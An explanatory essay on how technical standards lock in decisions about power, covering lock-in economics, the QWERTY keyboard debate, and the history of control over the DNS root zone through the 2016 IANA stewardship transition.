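# How technical standards lock in decisions about power, and when those decisions have been reversed: the DNS root, TCP/IP, email, payment cards and AI agent protocols

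## Why standards contain decisions about power, and why they are hard to undo

TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries data across the internet, came out of a US Department of Defense research programme and first appeared in 1974. In 1982 a prominent networking specialist said that its designers had planned for a lifetime of "maybe 5 or 10 years" and that few people outside the department would use it. *The Embeddedness of Technological Systems* (Garud and Jain, 1996) quotes the remark as an example of what the industry then expected. TCP/IP is still the internet's basic standard, and decisions its designers made for a small community of researchers now apply to billions of people.

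A standard, or protocol, is a shared set of rules that lets separately built systems work together. Many standards come from an official body. Others are de facto standards, which hold because most people use them, with or without official adoption. Most of the rules in a standard are dull, such as the order of the fields in a message or the voltage on a wire. But some features are governance choices, which settle who may decide, admit, refuse, charge or identify others. Examples include letting one organisation edit the master list of a naming system, or limiting which banks may join a payment network. Governance choices often create a control point, a place in the system where one party can allow, block or price what others do.

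The Domain Name System (the internet's directory of names), TCP/IP, email and the payment card networks all contain governance choices that people later tried to change, with mixed success. Companies are now writing standards for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks using tools, services or other agents. Those standards will also settle who can vouch for others, refuse them or charge them.

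The standards lawyer Brad Biddle sorts standards into three groups by who writes them. Formal standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), follow official or accredited procedures. Industry consortia, such as the World Wide Web Consortium, are associations that companies and other organisations form around a particular technology, and they set their own membership terms. Single-company standards belong to one firm. IBM's Systems Network Architecture, from 1974, connected IBM's computers well but worked poorly with other makers' machines. In 2010, Biddle, Andrew White and Sean Woods counted 251 interoperability standards in a laptop. Consortia had produced 44 percent of them, formal bodies 36 percent and single companies 20 percent.

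Computers on the internet send data in packets, small blocks that each carry the IP addresses of the sender and receiver. An IP address is a number that tells the network where to deliver a packet. People use a readable domain name, such as example.org, instead, and software looks up its IP address. A server is a computer that answers requests from other computers. To prove who sent a message, systems use pairs of keys. The owner keeps one key private and publishes the other, the public key. The owner can use the private key to compute a digital signature on a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The check does not reveal who the holder is, so software relies on a certificate, a signed statement by a third party that a given public key belongs to a given name. Whoever issues the certificates that software accepts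 therefore holds a control point.

### How users get stuck

A standard usually becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which economists call a network effect. Its installed base is the equipment, software and users that already depend on it. Lock-in means that each user would lose more than they gain by changing a choice unless many others changed too.

Suppose 100 people use an old standard that is worth 10 to each of them by itself, plus 0.1 for every other user. Each person then gets 10 + 9.9 = 19.9. A new standard is worth 14 by itself, plus the same 0.1 for every other user, but each person who switches loses 2 in the process. Someone who switches alone gets 14 − 2 = 12, which is 7.9 less than before. If all 100 switch, each gets 14 + 9.9 − 2 = 21.9, which is 2 more than before. If k other people have already switched, staying is worth 19.9 − 0.1k and switching is worth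 12 + 0.1k, so switching is better only once k reaches 40.

| Others who have switched | Value of staying | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.9 | 12.0 |
| 20 | 17.9 | 14.0 |
| 39 | 16.0 | 15.9 |
| 40 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| 99 | 10.0 | 21.9 |

Everyone prefers the new standard, but nobody switches first because each person is unsure whether the others would follow. If each of the 100 knew the others' figures for certain and could watch them choose in turn, the first person would switch at once, knowing the rest would follow. Real users seldom know this much about each other.

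*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines gradual changes of standard. Early adopters bear a disproportionate share of the losses because they are incompatible with nearly everybody for a while, and this can lead to what Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. In the example, the first person to switch loses 7.9 at that moment, the next loses 7.7, and the first 40 together lose 160. A sponsor would have to cover those losses to set off a change that is worth 200 to the whole group.

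Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite failure, excess momentum, in which a new standard wins even though it strands those who stay with the old one. If the new standard is worth only 11 and all 100 switch, each ends up 1 worse off than before. Yet once 55 have switched, perhaps after a sales campaign, the other 45 do better by following than by staying. They point out that suppliers can exploit these dynamics, since a temporary price cut can keep a rival out permanently and an early product announcement can be decisive.

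Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, uses an imaginary island to explain how one standard can win by chance. Cars arrive all at once, and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they mix, but then one side gets ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, and soon everyone drives there. The winning side need not be the better one, nobody could have predicted which side would win, and small incentives to individual drivers will not reverse the outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, likewise concludes that the usual tax or subsidy policies do not easily shift a technology that has locked in. In the example of the 100 users, a subsidy of 1 per person lowers the threshold from 40 to 35, and still nobody moves. Sweden did change sides of the road in 1967, but it did so by law,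 for every driver on the same day.

The best-known historical case is the typewriter keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) used it to introduce economists to path dependence, in which remote and even accidental events can strongly influence the outcome of a sequence of changes. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged an alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to stop the typebars from clashing, and Remington took over production in 1873. In the early 1880s there were perhaps 5,000 such machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, some with a layout called Ideal, whose home row held ten letters that are enough to write over 70 percent of English words. By 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars were offering QWERTY as well.

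David gives three reasons why the QWERTY keyboard became locked in. First, a typewriter and a typist's training were each worth more if they matched. Second, costs fell with scale, because each additional QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine a better purchase for the next employer, and each additional machine made QWERTY training a better investment. Third, the investment in training was hard to reverse. Retraining typists was becoming more expensive while changing a machine's keys was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

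### Was a better outcome available?

David also thought that the industry had standardised on the wrong system, but his critics have better evidence on this point. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found almost no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to its main rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the gain from Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy report, which they describe in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak became 75 percent faster, against 28 percent for eighteen who took further training on QWERTY. But the report compared the first test with the last for Dvorak, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for QWERTY, which by itself cut the measured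 QWERTY gain by almost half. According to a later investigator, Earle Strong, the experiment was run by Dvorak himself, then a lieutenant commander and the owner of the patent.

Strong ran his own test for the US government in the mid-1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the Dvorak layout. They then improved more slowly than ten QWERTY typists of matched skill who also received extra training. West (1998), in *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, found a 4.0 percent advantage for Dvorak when eight experienced typists typed common pairs of letters. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, argues that QWERTY and its French and German relatives met their users' needs efficiently. An advantage of a few percent would hardly justify retraining anybody, so the keyboard is poor evidence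 that markets lock in bad standards, though it is still decent evidence that a standard can outlive the mechanical problem that gave rise to it.

The more general objection concerns what should count as an error. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In first-degree cases an early choice persists and does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left for life. In second-degree cases people choose sensibly on what they know, but later learn that another option would have been better, by which time changing is too expensive. In third-degree cases people knew of a better outcome and could have achieved it, but did not. Liebowitz and Margolis call such an outcome "remediable" and regard only this kind as a market failure. This test is hard to meet because it includes the cost of bringing people together. If informing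 and organising the 100 users would cost more than 200, the outcome is not a market failure by this test.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that avoidable errors last, because somebody can profit from correcting them. The owner of the better technology can subsidise early adopters and recover the money from later ones. In Arthur's table illustrating lock-in, the technology that starts out better ends up worse than its rival if enough people adopt it. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 prospective adopters, the owner of the technology that starts out worse could afford inducements of 2,090, against 1,450 for the other owner. David maintained in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that the policy implications of his theory were subtler than these critics assumed. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer are less confident than Liebowitz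 and Margolis that private interest leads to efficient outcomes. Firms with a large installed base often earn more when rivals' products are incompatible with theirs, even where this is inefficient, so Farrell and Klemperer favour public policies that encourage compatibility.

The dispute over efficiency settles less about governance than one might expect. The test Liebowitz and Margolis propose concerns total wealth, so a standard could easily pass it and still leave one organisation able to refuse or charge everybody else. Second-degree lock-in, which they accept as common, is enough to keep that organisation in place. Their remedy also gives a standard's owner power, because an owner who can subsidise the first 40 users and recoup the cost from the other 60 can set terms for all 100. The test is still useful, since a complaint about an old decision is much stronger if a workable alternative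 existed when people made it. In *The Battle Between Standards*, Maathuis and Smit ask whether this was so when TCP/IP defeated OSI, the rival family of protocols from ISO.

### Do designs have politics?

The philosopher Langdon Winner's 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* is the classic statement of the view that technologies can contain decisions about power. Winner argued that some technologies almost require a particular political arrangement, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command. He also argued that designers sometimes settle a dispute by building the answer into an object. His example was a set of low overpasses on Long Island. By his account, the planner Robert Moses had them built too low for buses in order to keep poor and Black New Yorkers away from the public beach at Jones Beach. Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, applied the argument to standards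 in *Protocol Politics* (2009). In her view, the engineers who design protocols make decisions about privacy, access and the distribution of scarce resources such as internet addresses, and few members of the public are watching when they do.

The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied to Winner in 1999 that the bridge story was wrong. The parkway rules already barred buses and commercial vehicles, so the low overpasses excluded few people whom the law had not. The bridges' effect depended on traffic law and on who owned a car. A protocol's effects likewise depend on who controls it and under what rules. A master list of names does little harm if a clerk with no discretion runs it, but a government that wants to punish someone can do great harm with it.

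In *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border*, the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis (2026) argues that much of the internet's core infrastructure was under American jurisdiction for decades. Washington seldom intervened, he says, but other governments still passed laws to keep data within their own borders because it could intervene. If he is right, a control point has effects before anybody uses it. The evidence is mixed, however, because one of his main examples is the rush to pass such laws after Edward Snowden disclosed surveillance that the United States had actually carried out.

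Winner's critics are right that nobody can determine a standard's effects from its text alone. But DeNardis's point still holds, because a design makes some uses of power easier and others harder, and institutions determine whether anyone takes up the easier ones. Anyone who proposes to change the arrangement has to consider both the design and the institutions.

### Three kinds of reopening

A reopening is a later change to an entrenched choice, and people use the word "reform" for three different kinds. A change of rule alters what the standard permits or requires, such as by capping a fee or adding a check that software must perform. A change of decider moves authority over the rules to another body and may leave the rules unchanged. A change of power in practice alters who can allow, block or price what others do, and it can happen without any formal decision, for instance when most users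 gradually move to a few large providers.

One of these changes often happens without the others. If a regulator caps one fee and the network raises another to make up for it, the rule has changed but power in practice has not. Komaitis makes a similar point about 2016, when the US government gave up its formal oversight of the internet's central naming and numbering functions. The decider changed, but in his view the country kept "structural leverage" because the new arrangement remained within American jurisdiction.

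They also require different things of existing users. The example of the 100 users applies to changing a rule that everyone's equipment has to follow, where each person must spend 2 and wait for 40 others. Transferring authority over the rules to a new body requires nothing of users. It needs agreement only among the few parties that hold or claim that authority, but they may be harder to persuade than a large number of users.

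## How the Domain Name System put control in one file

The organisations that own internet names run most of the Domain Name System (DNS) themselves. The exception is the root zone, a small file that lists every top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .com or .jp) and the servers that answer queries about it. In 2000 the file held 252 top-level domains, and a company under contract to the US government kept it on a computer in Herndon, Virginia.

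### One lookup, step by step

When someone opens www.potaroo.net, the example in APNIC Labs' *The Root of the DNS*, their computer sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for users and is usually run by an internet provider. A resolver that has just started has no stored answers, so it goes through four steps.

1. It picks an address from a list of root servers that came with its software, and asks that server for the current list.
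2. It asks a root server for www.potaroo.net. The root server holds only the root zone, so it replies with the servers for .net.
3. It asks a .net server, which replies with the servers for potaroo.net.
4. It asks one of those servers and receives the IP address.

In 2000 a name ending in .shop failed at step 2 because the root zone had no entry for .shop. Even if servers had been ready to answer for .shop names, the resolver could not have found them. Whoever edits the root zone therefore decides which top-level domains exist for nearly all users, and who runs each one. Applicants still compete for entries. CircleID, a news site about internet infrastructure, reported 1,615 active applications in the 2026 round for new top-level domains, including 13 for .agent, of which at most one can succeed.

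Step 1 is the weak point in this control because the DNS protocol doesn't specify which root servers a resolver must use. The root zone has authority because almost everybody keeps the default addresses that come with their software. *Competing DNS Roots* (Mueller, 2001) reported that 90 percent of the world's computers depended on one program, BIND. BIND came with the addresses of the established root servers, and few operators ever changed them, according to *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (Froomkin, 2000).

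### Thirteen servers and twelve operators

The list in the software has 13 entries, named A to M. APNIC's *Governance of the DNS root zone* (2025) traces the number to the 512-byte reply that every DNS program could be relied on to accept. Engineers thought at most 13 names with their addresses would fit in it. Each letter now stands for many machines that share an address, and in March 2026 there were 2,016 machines in total.

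Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, arranged informally for willing organisations to run these servers, without a formal competition, contracts or payment. *History of the Root Server System* (2016), by RSSAC, the committee that advises on the root servers, describes these arrangements. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory volunteered in 1985, partly so that the military network would have a root server if it had to disconnect from the rest. In July 1987, participants in a one-hour session at an engineering meeting agreed on three more hosts: the University of Maryland, NASA and a polytechnic in New York State. The first server outside the United States opened in Stockholm in 1991.

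By 1995 there were nine root servers, and the list of them was nearing the 512-byte limit on a reply. Engineers made room for four more by giving all the servers names with the same ending, which a reply needs to carry only once. Postel set up J and K at Network Solutions and L and M at his own institute, intending to move each to a suitable operator. He wanted places that lacked a server, had good connections and could show support from the community they would serve. K went to the European address registry, RIPE NCC, and M to a Japanese research project, WIDE. Postel died in October 1998, and nobody took over the task. J stayed where it was, so Verisign, which later bought Network Solutions, runs both A and J, and the 13 servers have only 12 operators.

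### Why a hierarchy replaced HOSTS.TXT

Before the DNS, a single file listed the name and address of each computer on the ARPANET, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew. The Network Information Center at SRI, a research institute in California, kept this file, called HOSTS.TXT, from 1972. Whenever a computer was added, the centre had to edit the file and every site needed a new copy. According to *Alphabet Soup*, a history of the DNS, the file held over 400 names and nicknames by 1981, and engineers already found it awkward.

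Paul Mockapetris, a colleague of Postel's, published the replacement for HOSTS.TXT in 1983. In his design, whoever runs a domain has authority over every name in it until they delegate part of it to someone else. The operator of .edu delegates miami.edu to the University of Miami, which can then add www.miami.edu without telling anyone. Compared with HOSTS.TXT, which was also a single file, this hierarchy moved most naming decisions away from the centre. Only the decision about who could have a top-level domain stayed there.

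The designers thought a good deal about future users. *The problem of future users* (Malcic, 2016) quotes a 1982 note by David Clark of MIT, written when the internet had at most 25 active networks and a few hundred computers. Clark passed on advice to plan for 1,000 networks, or 25,000 computers at 25 per network. The internet grew far larger than that, but the hierarchy coped.

The designers' assumptions about people lasted less well. They expected users to belong to organisations, so they named the first top-level domains after kinds of organisation (GOV, EDU, COM, MIL and ORG), though they had no direct technical reason to do so. They also expected each domain to have a "responsible person" who would deal with misbehaving machines. Elizabeth Feinler, who headed the Network Information Center, complained in 1985 that many people with that title were vice presidents and the like, who forgot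 their duties or refused to do them.

They also did not expect a market. In 1994 Postel set out the rules for domains in RFC 1591, one of the numbered Requests for Comments in which internet engineers publish standards and notes. He called concerns about "rights" and "ownership" of domains inappropriate. He also thought it "extremely unlikely that any other TLDs will be created", meaning top-level domains beyond the existing generic ones and the two-letter country codes (reprinted in Domain Mondo, 2015). This was a reasonable guess because demand was still small, but it was wrong within about two years.

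### The case for a single root

The fullest defence of having one root is the Internet Architecture Board's *IAB Technical Comment on the Unique DNS Root* (RFC 2826, 2000). The Board, a committee that advises on the internet's technical design, argued that a name must lead to the same place whoever uses it, because people pass names to strangers in links and emails.

The Board then argued that the DNS cannot work with two independent editors of the same domain. A resolver accepts the first answer it finds and cannot tell that another server would have given a different one. Two editors could divide the names, with one taking those with an odd number of letters and the other taking the rest, but they would first have to agree on that rule, and the result would again be one set of names under one set of rules. The Board also warned that the preset root server addresses in resolvers are often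 years out of date, so it would be very hard to get every resolver to stop using a root server that turned malicious.

From this the Board concluded that more than one public root was "not technically feasible". Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, replied that several were already running on the same protocol and software. A rival root can copy the official file exactly, add new domains to it, or assign an existing domain to someone else. Users of the two roots get conflicting answers only in the last case, and no alternative root had reassigned an official domain.

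The Board was right that names need one agreed list, but that is not a reason for any particular organisation to edit it. ICANN, the body that has managed the root zone since 1998, and its supporters nevertheless used the document to argue that ICANN should. Mueller's middle case is less stable than it looks, because the two roots conflict if the official root later adds a domain that a rival already offers, as soon happened with .biz.

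### Why few resolvers followed the alternative roots

The first organised alternative roots appeared in 1996, shortly after Network Solutions began charging for names. Eugene Kashpureff's AlterNIC and other small ventures offered endings that the official root lacked, such as .web and .biz, and in 1997 the entrepreneur Paul Garrin's Name.Space offered hundreds more. Kashpureff also diverted visitors from InterNIC's official registration site to a protest page, which let them continue to their destination, according to Slashdot's *When the Internet Nearly Fractured*. By mid-2000 an estimated 0.3 percent of the world's name servers used an alternative root.

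Switching was very easy for a resolver's operator. The alternative roots also carried all the official domains, so users lost nothing, unlike the first person to switch in the example of the 100 users. But they gained almost nothing either, because hardly anyone had a name in the new domains. A name in .web could be reached through only about 0.3 percent of name servers, so people had little reason to buy the names that would have made switching worthwhile.

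New.net, which launched in 2001 with venture capital and 20 new domains, tried to break this circle in two ways. It gave users a browser plug-in, so they did not need their provider's help, and made agreements with medium-sized internet providers. Mueller thought a company as large as America Online or Microsoft could have made an alternative root viable, but neither tried.

The rivals would have preferred to have their domains in the official file. Name.Space, the operator of .web and New.net's founders all applied to ICANN for domains, and none succeeded. In 2000 ICANN charged a non-refundable $50,000 per application, received requests from 43 organisations for nearly 300 names, and approved seven. Its board avoided .web because a rival root was using it, but gave .biz to a new operator even though a businesswoman, Leah Gallegos, was already running a .biz outside the official root. Mueller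 concluded that alternative roots grew when the official one was slow to add domains and shrank when there was hope that it would add more. Later events fit this fairly well, since ICANN had added over 1,200 domains by late 2016 and no alternative root became a serious competitor.

### Who had authority over the file?

In 1972 Postel, then a graduate student, proposed a "czar (me?)" to hand out the numbers that network protocols need. He took on the job, and it grew until he was deciding which top-level domains to create and personally choosing who would run each country's domain. From about 1988 his operation was called the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). It was never a separate legal body, and no act of Congress mentioned it. The Defense Department paid for it through grants to his university.

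In 1993 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, engaged Network Solutions to register non-military names and run the computers that held the root zone. NSF expected to spend about $1 million a year. The agreement was meant to keep policy in Postel's hands, but a different agency was paying him, and the agreement linked the company to him by citing an earlier RFC that gave IANA discretion over network numbers. RFC 1591, which described IANA as the overall authority for domain names too, came out a year later and, as Froomkin notes, arguably did not bind the company.

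This mattered little while names were free. In September 1995 the NSF let Network Solutions charge $50 a year for each name, and its monopoly on .com grew into a business worth billions. New top-level domains would bring competition. Postel supported adding 150 of them in the first year, but trademark owners feared having to defend their brands in every one.

An international committee formed in November 1996 worked out a compromise called the Generic Top Level Domain Memorandum of Understanding (gTLD-MoU). It proposed seven new top-level domains, which many competing companies would sell through one shared registry, and an oversight committee with seats for trademark owners and two United Nations agencies. Gilmore, who took part, recalls in *Jon Postel's papers* (2025) that almost a hundred companies paid tens of thousands of dollars each to join. Their registry was processing test transactions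 and lacked only seven entries in the root zone, which were never added. The plan met strong opposition, and in July 1997 the US Commerce Department opened its own consultation on the DNS. In the view of Snyder, Komaitis and Robachevsky in *The History of IANA* (2017), this amounted to asserting control in the committee's place.

A lawsuit that year had already shown how unclear the arrangement was. In March 1997 Garrin's company asked Network Solutions to add some 530 domains. Network Solutions replied that only IANA could authorise this. IANA said that it had no authority over Network Solutions and could not create new domains without a consensus of the internet community. Network Solutions then asked the NSF, which had signed its contract, and followed the NSF's instruction of 25 June to add nothing until the government had reviewed its policy.

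### January 1998: eight servers change their source

On 28 January 1998 Postel emailed operators of the root servers, asking them to copy the root zone from a machine at IANA. Until then, the other 12 servers had copied it from server A at Network Solutions. The data would stay the same, but Postel called the change "a small step" towards a time when IANA would edit and publish the file directly. Simon (2002) reproduces the email in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*

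The operators of eight of the 12 servers did as he asked. According to Domain Mondo, the other four servers were those of NASA, the Defense Department, the Army laboratory and Network Solutions. Gilmore recalls that one operator, probably the Army's, told Network Solutions about the request, and the company alerted Ira Magaziner, the White House adviser in charge of internet policy. Magaziner phoned Postel, with university lawyers on the line, and in Gilmore's account told him to reverse the change or never work on the internet again. On 3 February Postel asked the operators to go back to server A and announced that a "test" had finished.

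The original email does not mention a test. Simon has a recorded interview in which Magaziner says Postel suggested the word "test" to save face. Postel's friends give different accounts of what he wanted. Gilmore believes he feared Network Solutions would refuse to publish the seven new domains. Touch (2025), replying to Gilmore, remembers Postel wanting to show that moving the root was easy, so that no organisation could claim control just because change was difficult. The accounts are compatible, but both date from 27 years after the event. The email is better evidence, and it describes a real transfer of control.

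If Postel had then added the seven domains, eight root servers would have listed them and five would not. A resolver that chose a root server at random would have failed to find them 38 percent of the time. He could therefore safely change the source of the file, but he could not safely change its contents unless the remaining operators agreed or every resolver stopped using their servers.

The episode shows two kinds of power. Neither Postel nor the government had contracts with most of the root server operators. Postel could not have compelled them, but one email was enough because they trusted him. Antony (1998), in a mailing-list post written as the reversal became public, thought that the root servers had belonged to nobody and had run on their operators' consensus. But Magaziner only needed to persuade Postel, whose institute depended on government money, and the operators reversed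 the change at Postel's request as readily as they had made it.

### The approval chain in 2000

After this the government put its authority in writing. The White Paper, a Commerce Department policy statement of June 1998, called for a private non-profit corporation to manage names and numbers. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, was founded in California that autumn and took over IANA's work in December. Commerce took over the government's agreement with Network Solutions and amended it to require written government approval for every change to the root zone. Verisign took on the company's role when it bought Network Solutions in 2000.

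| Link | What it could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Choose which changes to propose, and set conditions for those who ran or sold names in the generic domains | Edit the file, or keep its role if Commerce withdrew it |
| US Commerce Department | Approve or refuse any change, and replace ICANN at 120 days' notice | Make foreign root servers or private resolvers use the file |
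| Verisign | Edit and publish the file, and run two of the 13 root servers | Add or remove a top-level domain without written approval |
| Other root server operators | Copy the file from another source, as eight servers had done in 1998 | Change what the official file contained |

The Palestinian domain, .ps, shows how this chain of approval worked. Palestinians first persuaded the keepers of the international list of country codes to add "ps". IANA, by then part of ICANN, certified that the domain should go into the root and accepted an application from a Palestinian academic to run it. The Commerce Department then had to approve the entry in writing before Network Solutions could insert it.

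Commerce could in principle have used the same power to remove a country. Most users would have lost access to that country's names as stored copies expired, until the managers of other servers put the entry back by hand. Froomkin, a law professor, thought this could work only once, because every root server abroad would immediately stop copying the American file. ICANN held the everyday power. As a condition of registering a name in .com, .net or .org, it could require people to publish their contact details and accept arbitration if a trademark owner complained.

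Froomkin also argued that the arrangement was illegal. If Commerce controlled ICANN's decisions, it was making rules without the public notice and court review that American law requires of agencies. If it did not, it had handed public power to a private company without permission from Congress. In practice only Commerce could hold ICANN to account, and Commerce wanted its own policy to look like a success.

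The White Paper had expected the government to withdraw by September 2000, but Commerce kept its power of approval until 2016.

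## How the United States gave up its role in the root zone, and what stayed the same

The US Commerce Department had two agreements with ICANN, and the fight over the 2016 handover concerned the second, less famous one. Steve Crocker, then chair of ICANN's board, distinguishes them in a correction to Huston's *NANOG 68* (2016), a short history of IANA. The first agreement covered ICANN's general conduct. It began in 1998 as a memorandum of understanding and in 2009 became a set of commitments to regular public reviews. The second was a procurement contract for the IANA functions, which include processing requests to change the root zone. Commerce loosened the first agreement over the years but renewed the second several times almost unchanged.

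### Why a temporary role lasted 18 years

At first Commerce had a decent reason to stay past the September 2000 date in its White Paper. ICANN was new and had not yet reached agreements with most of the organisations that run country domains. Commerce extended the memorandum in 2000 and several times afterwards while ICANN worked through its list of tasks.

The United States changed its policy in June 2005, when Commerce published four principles for the DNS. The first committed the United States to keep authorising changes to the root zone, with no end date. A dispute that summer showed how this role could matter even when the United States did not formally refuse a change. ICANN's board had voted to negotiate a contract for .xxx, a domain for pornography. In August the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that dealt with ICANN,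 asked the board to wait, citing thousands of letters of protest. The chair of ICANN's committee of governments also asked for more time. The board delayed, rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it only in 2011, after an independent panel had sided with the applicant.

Other governments objected to one country having this position. At a United Nations summit in Tunis in November 2005, several of them pressed for an intergovernmental body to take over, but they got only a discussion forum, and the United States kept its role. Huston, the chief scientist of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, thinks such pressure may have been counterproductive, because people in Washington could reasonably conclude that a role other countries were so sure benefited the United States was worth keeping. He also guesses that American hostility to the International Telecommunication Union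 (ITU), the UN agency that most rivals of ICANN favoured, came from an old quarrel about telephone charges. Payments between phone companies under ITU rules had sent billions of dollars abroad, and AT&T had lobbied against them. This would help explain why the US government fought the ITU but worked happily with the UN's postal agency.

The contract also gave Commerce leverage over ICANN. In March 2012 NTIA cancelled a tender for the IANA functions, saying that no bid met its requirements. ICANN had to bid again, and won the contract that began on 1 October 2012.

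In June 2013 Edward Snowden began to disclose the scale of American surveillance. On 7 October the heads of ten organisations that run the internet's technical infrastructure, including ICANN, the Internet Architecture Board and all five regional address registries, met in Montevideo. In a joint statement they criticised the surveillance and called for faster globalisation of ICANN and the IANA functions. Earlier demands for change had come mostly from governments that wanted more control for themselves. These organisations had been Washington's main allies against the ITU, so their statement made it much harder to argue that the American role protected them.

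On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it would hand over its role if ICANN's community could produce an acceptable plan. NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016) lists the conditions. The plan needed broad support and had to preserve ICANN's "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, user groups and governments all take part. It also had to keep the DNS secure and stable, satisfy the organisations that use the IANA functions, and keep the internet open. NTIA would not accept a plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental body.

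NTIA described giving up its role as the last step of a policy dating from 1998. Huston suspects that the Snowden disclosures had made the role too damaging diplomatically to keep. The 2012 contract gives his view some support, because it included options to extend until 2019. But NTIA was not obliged to use those options, and it admitted that its role had long irritated foreign governments and prompted calls for the UN to take over.

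### How the contract ran out

The United States government gave up its role by letting a contract expire, without having to pass a law or transfer an asset.

NTIA had expected the plan by September 2015, when the first three years of the contract ended, but the community needed longer. Congress had meanwhile barred NTIA from spending money on giving up its role, first for the 2015 budget year and then for 2016. According to Crocker, NTIA split its first two-year option into two single years and used only one, which moved the end of the contract to 30 September 2016. ICANN delivered the plan in March 2016 and NTIA accepted it in June.

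ICANN moved the staff who perform the IANA functions into a new affiliate, Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), a separate non-profit company whose only member is ICANN. Three of PTI's five directors are employees of ICANN or PTI. About every five years, a review team examines PTI's work on names and can recommend giving that work to another operator, but ICANN's board must approve the recommendation. The address registries and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, have their own agreements with ICANN and can switch to another operator more easily.

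Nobody directly inherited Commerce's power to replace ICANN, but the community gained powers over ICANN's board. Five groups, representing address registries, country domains, generic domains, individual users and governments, can together reject a budget, remove a director or recall the whole board. A recall needs support from four of the five, with no more than one objecting. If the board refuses to comply, the groups can go to court in California. NTIA called these powers tools of last resort and hoped nobody would ever use them. So far the groups have used them mostly to approve changes to ICANN's bylaws, and they have never recalled the board.

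Producing the root zone needed one technical change, the removal of the step at which NTIA checked and authorised each edit. For 90 days, ICANN and Verisign ran a system without that step alongside the live one to check that it still produced a correct file. The test ended successfully in early July 2016.

| Task | Until 30 September 2016 | Since 1 October 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Process a request to change the root zone | ICANN | PTI, ICANN's affiliate |
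| Authorise the change | Commerce, through NTIA | No government |
| Edit and publish the file | Verisign, under an agreement with Commerce | Verisign, under an agreement with ICANN |
| Take the IANA work on names away from its operator | Commerce, when the contract came up | A review, with the approval of ICANN's board |
| Answer queries for the file | 12 root server operators | The same 12 |

### The case against, and what became of it

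Senator Ted Cruz, who led the opposition in Congress, warned that the handover would give the governments of Russia, China and Iran more influence over what people could say online. Other critics argued that ICANN would lose the legal protection that came with a government contract, face antitrust claims, and seek shelter with the United Nations. They also pointed to a change in ICANN's bylaws that raised the threshold for the board to reject the unanimous advice of governments from a simple majority to 60 percent, or from 9 to 10 of its 16 votes.

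Supporters replied that the government's job was "largely clerical", in NTIA's phrase, since it only checked that ICANN had followed its own procedures. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and Human Rights Watch backed the plan. NTIA pointed out that government officials still could not have a vote on ICANN's board. NTIA's outside experts thought a takeover by governments or companies was extremely unlikely.

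The Commerce Department's daily checks were clerical, and ending them alone could not have given much to Russia or China. Its power lay in the contract, because ICANN had to behave well enough to win it again. That power helps explain why foreign governments had resented the US role for so long, and why ICANN had spent two years preparing for that role to end.

In the last days of September, Arizona, Nevada, Oklahoma and Texas sued to stop the contract from expiring. They argued that the root zone was government property, which only Congress could give away, and that ICANN might interfere with state websites under .gov. Earlier that month, Congress's auditors had concluded that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. NTIA and ICANN had also agreed in writing that nobody could change .gov or .mil without the US government's approval. On 30 September a federal judge in Texas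 refused to intervene, and the contract ended at midnight.

The opponents' main predictions have not come true. No government or UN body controls ICANN, and the United States still controls .gov and .mil. Governments censor more of the internet than they did in 2016, but they do it by blocking sites on their own networks, which never required control of the root zone.

The supporters' predictions were more accurate, though not on everything. Users noticed nothing, as NTIA had promised, but demand for intergovernmental control continued. In 2019 Russia passed a law providing for its own national domain name system, and in February 2022 Russia and China jointly called for a larger ITU role in governing the internet. NTIA had predicted only that such calls would increase if the United States stayed, which nobody can check because it left.

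### What stayed in American hands

Verisign still edits the root zone file, under an agreement with ICANN (Huston, 2025, *The Governance of the Root of the DNS*). Verisign also kept its .com business through the transition. In September 2016 ICANN extended the company's .com contract until 2024 without inviting other bids, and it has since renewed the contract until 2030.

The Commerce Department gave up its say over the root zone but kept a separate agreement with Verisign that limits the wholesale price of names in .com, the zone's most valuable domain. A 2018 amendment let Verisign raise that price by up to 7 percent in four of every six years, and it rose from $7.85 to $10.26 by September 2024. With more than 150 million .com names, each extra dollar per name brings Verisign over $150 million a year.

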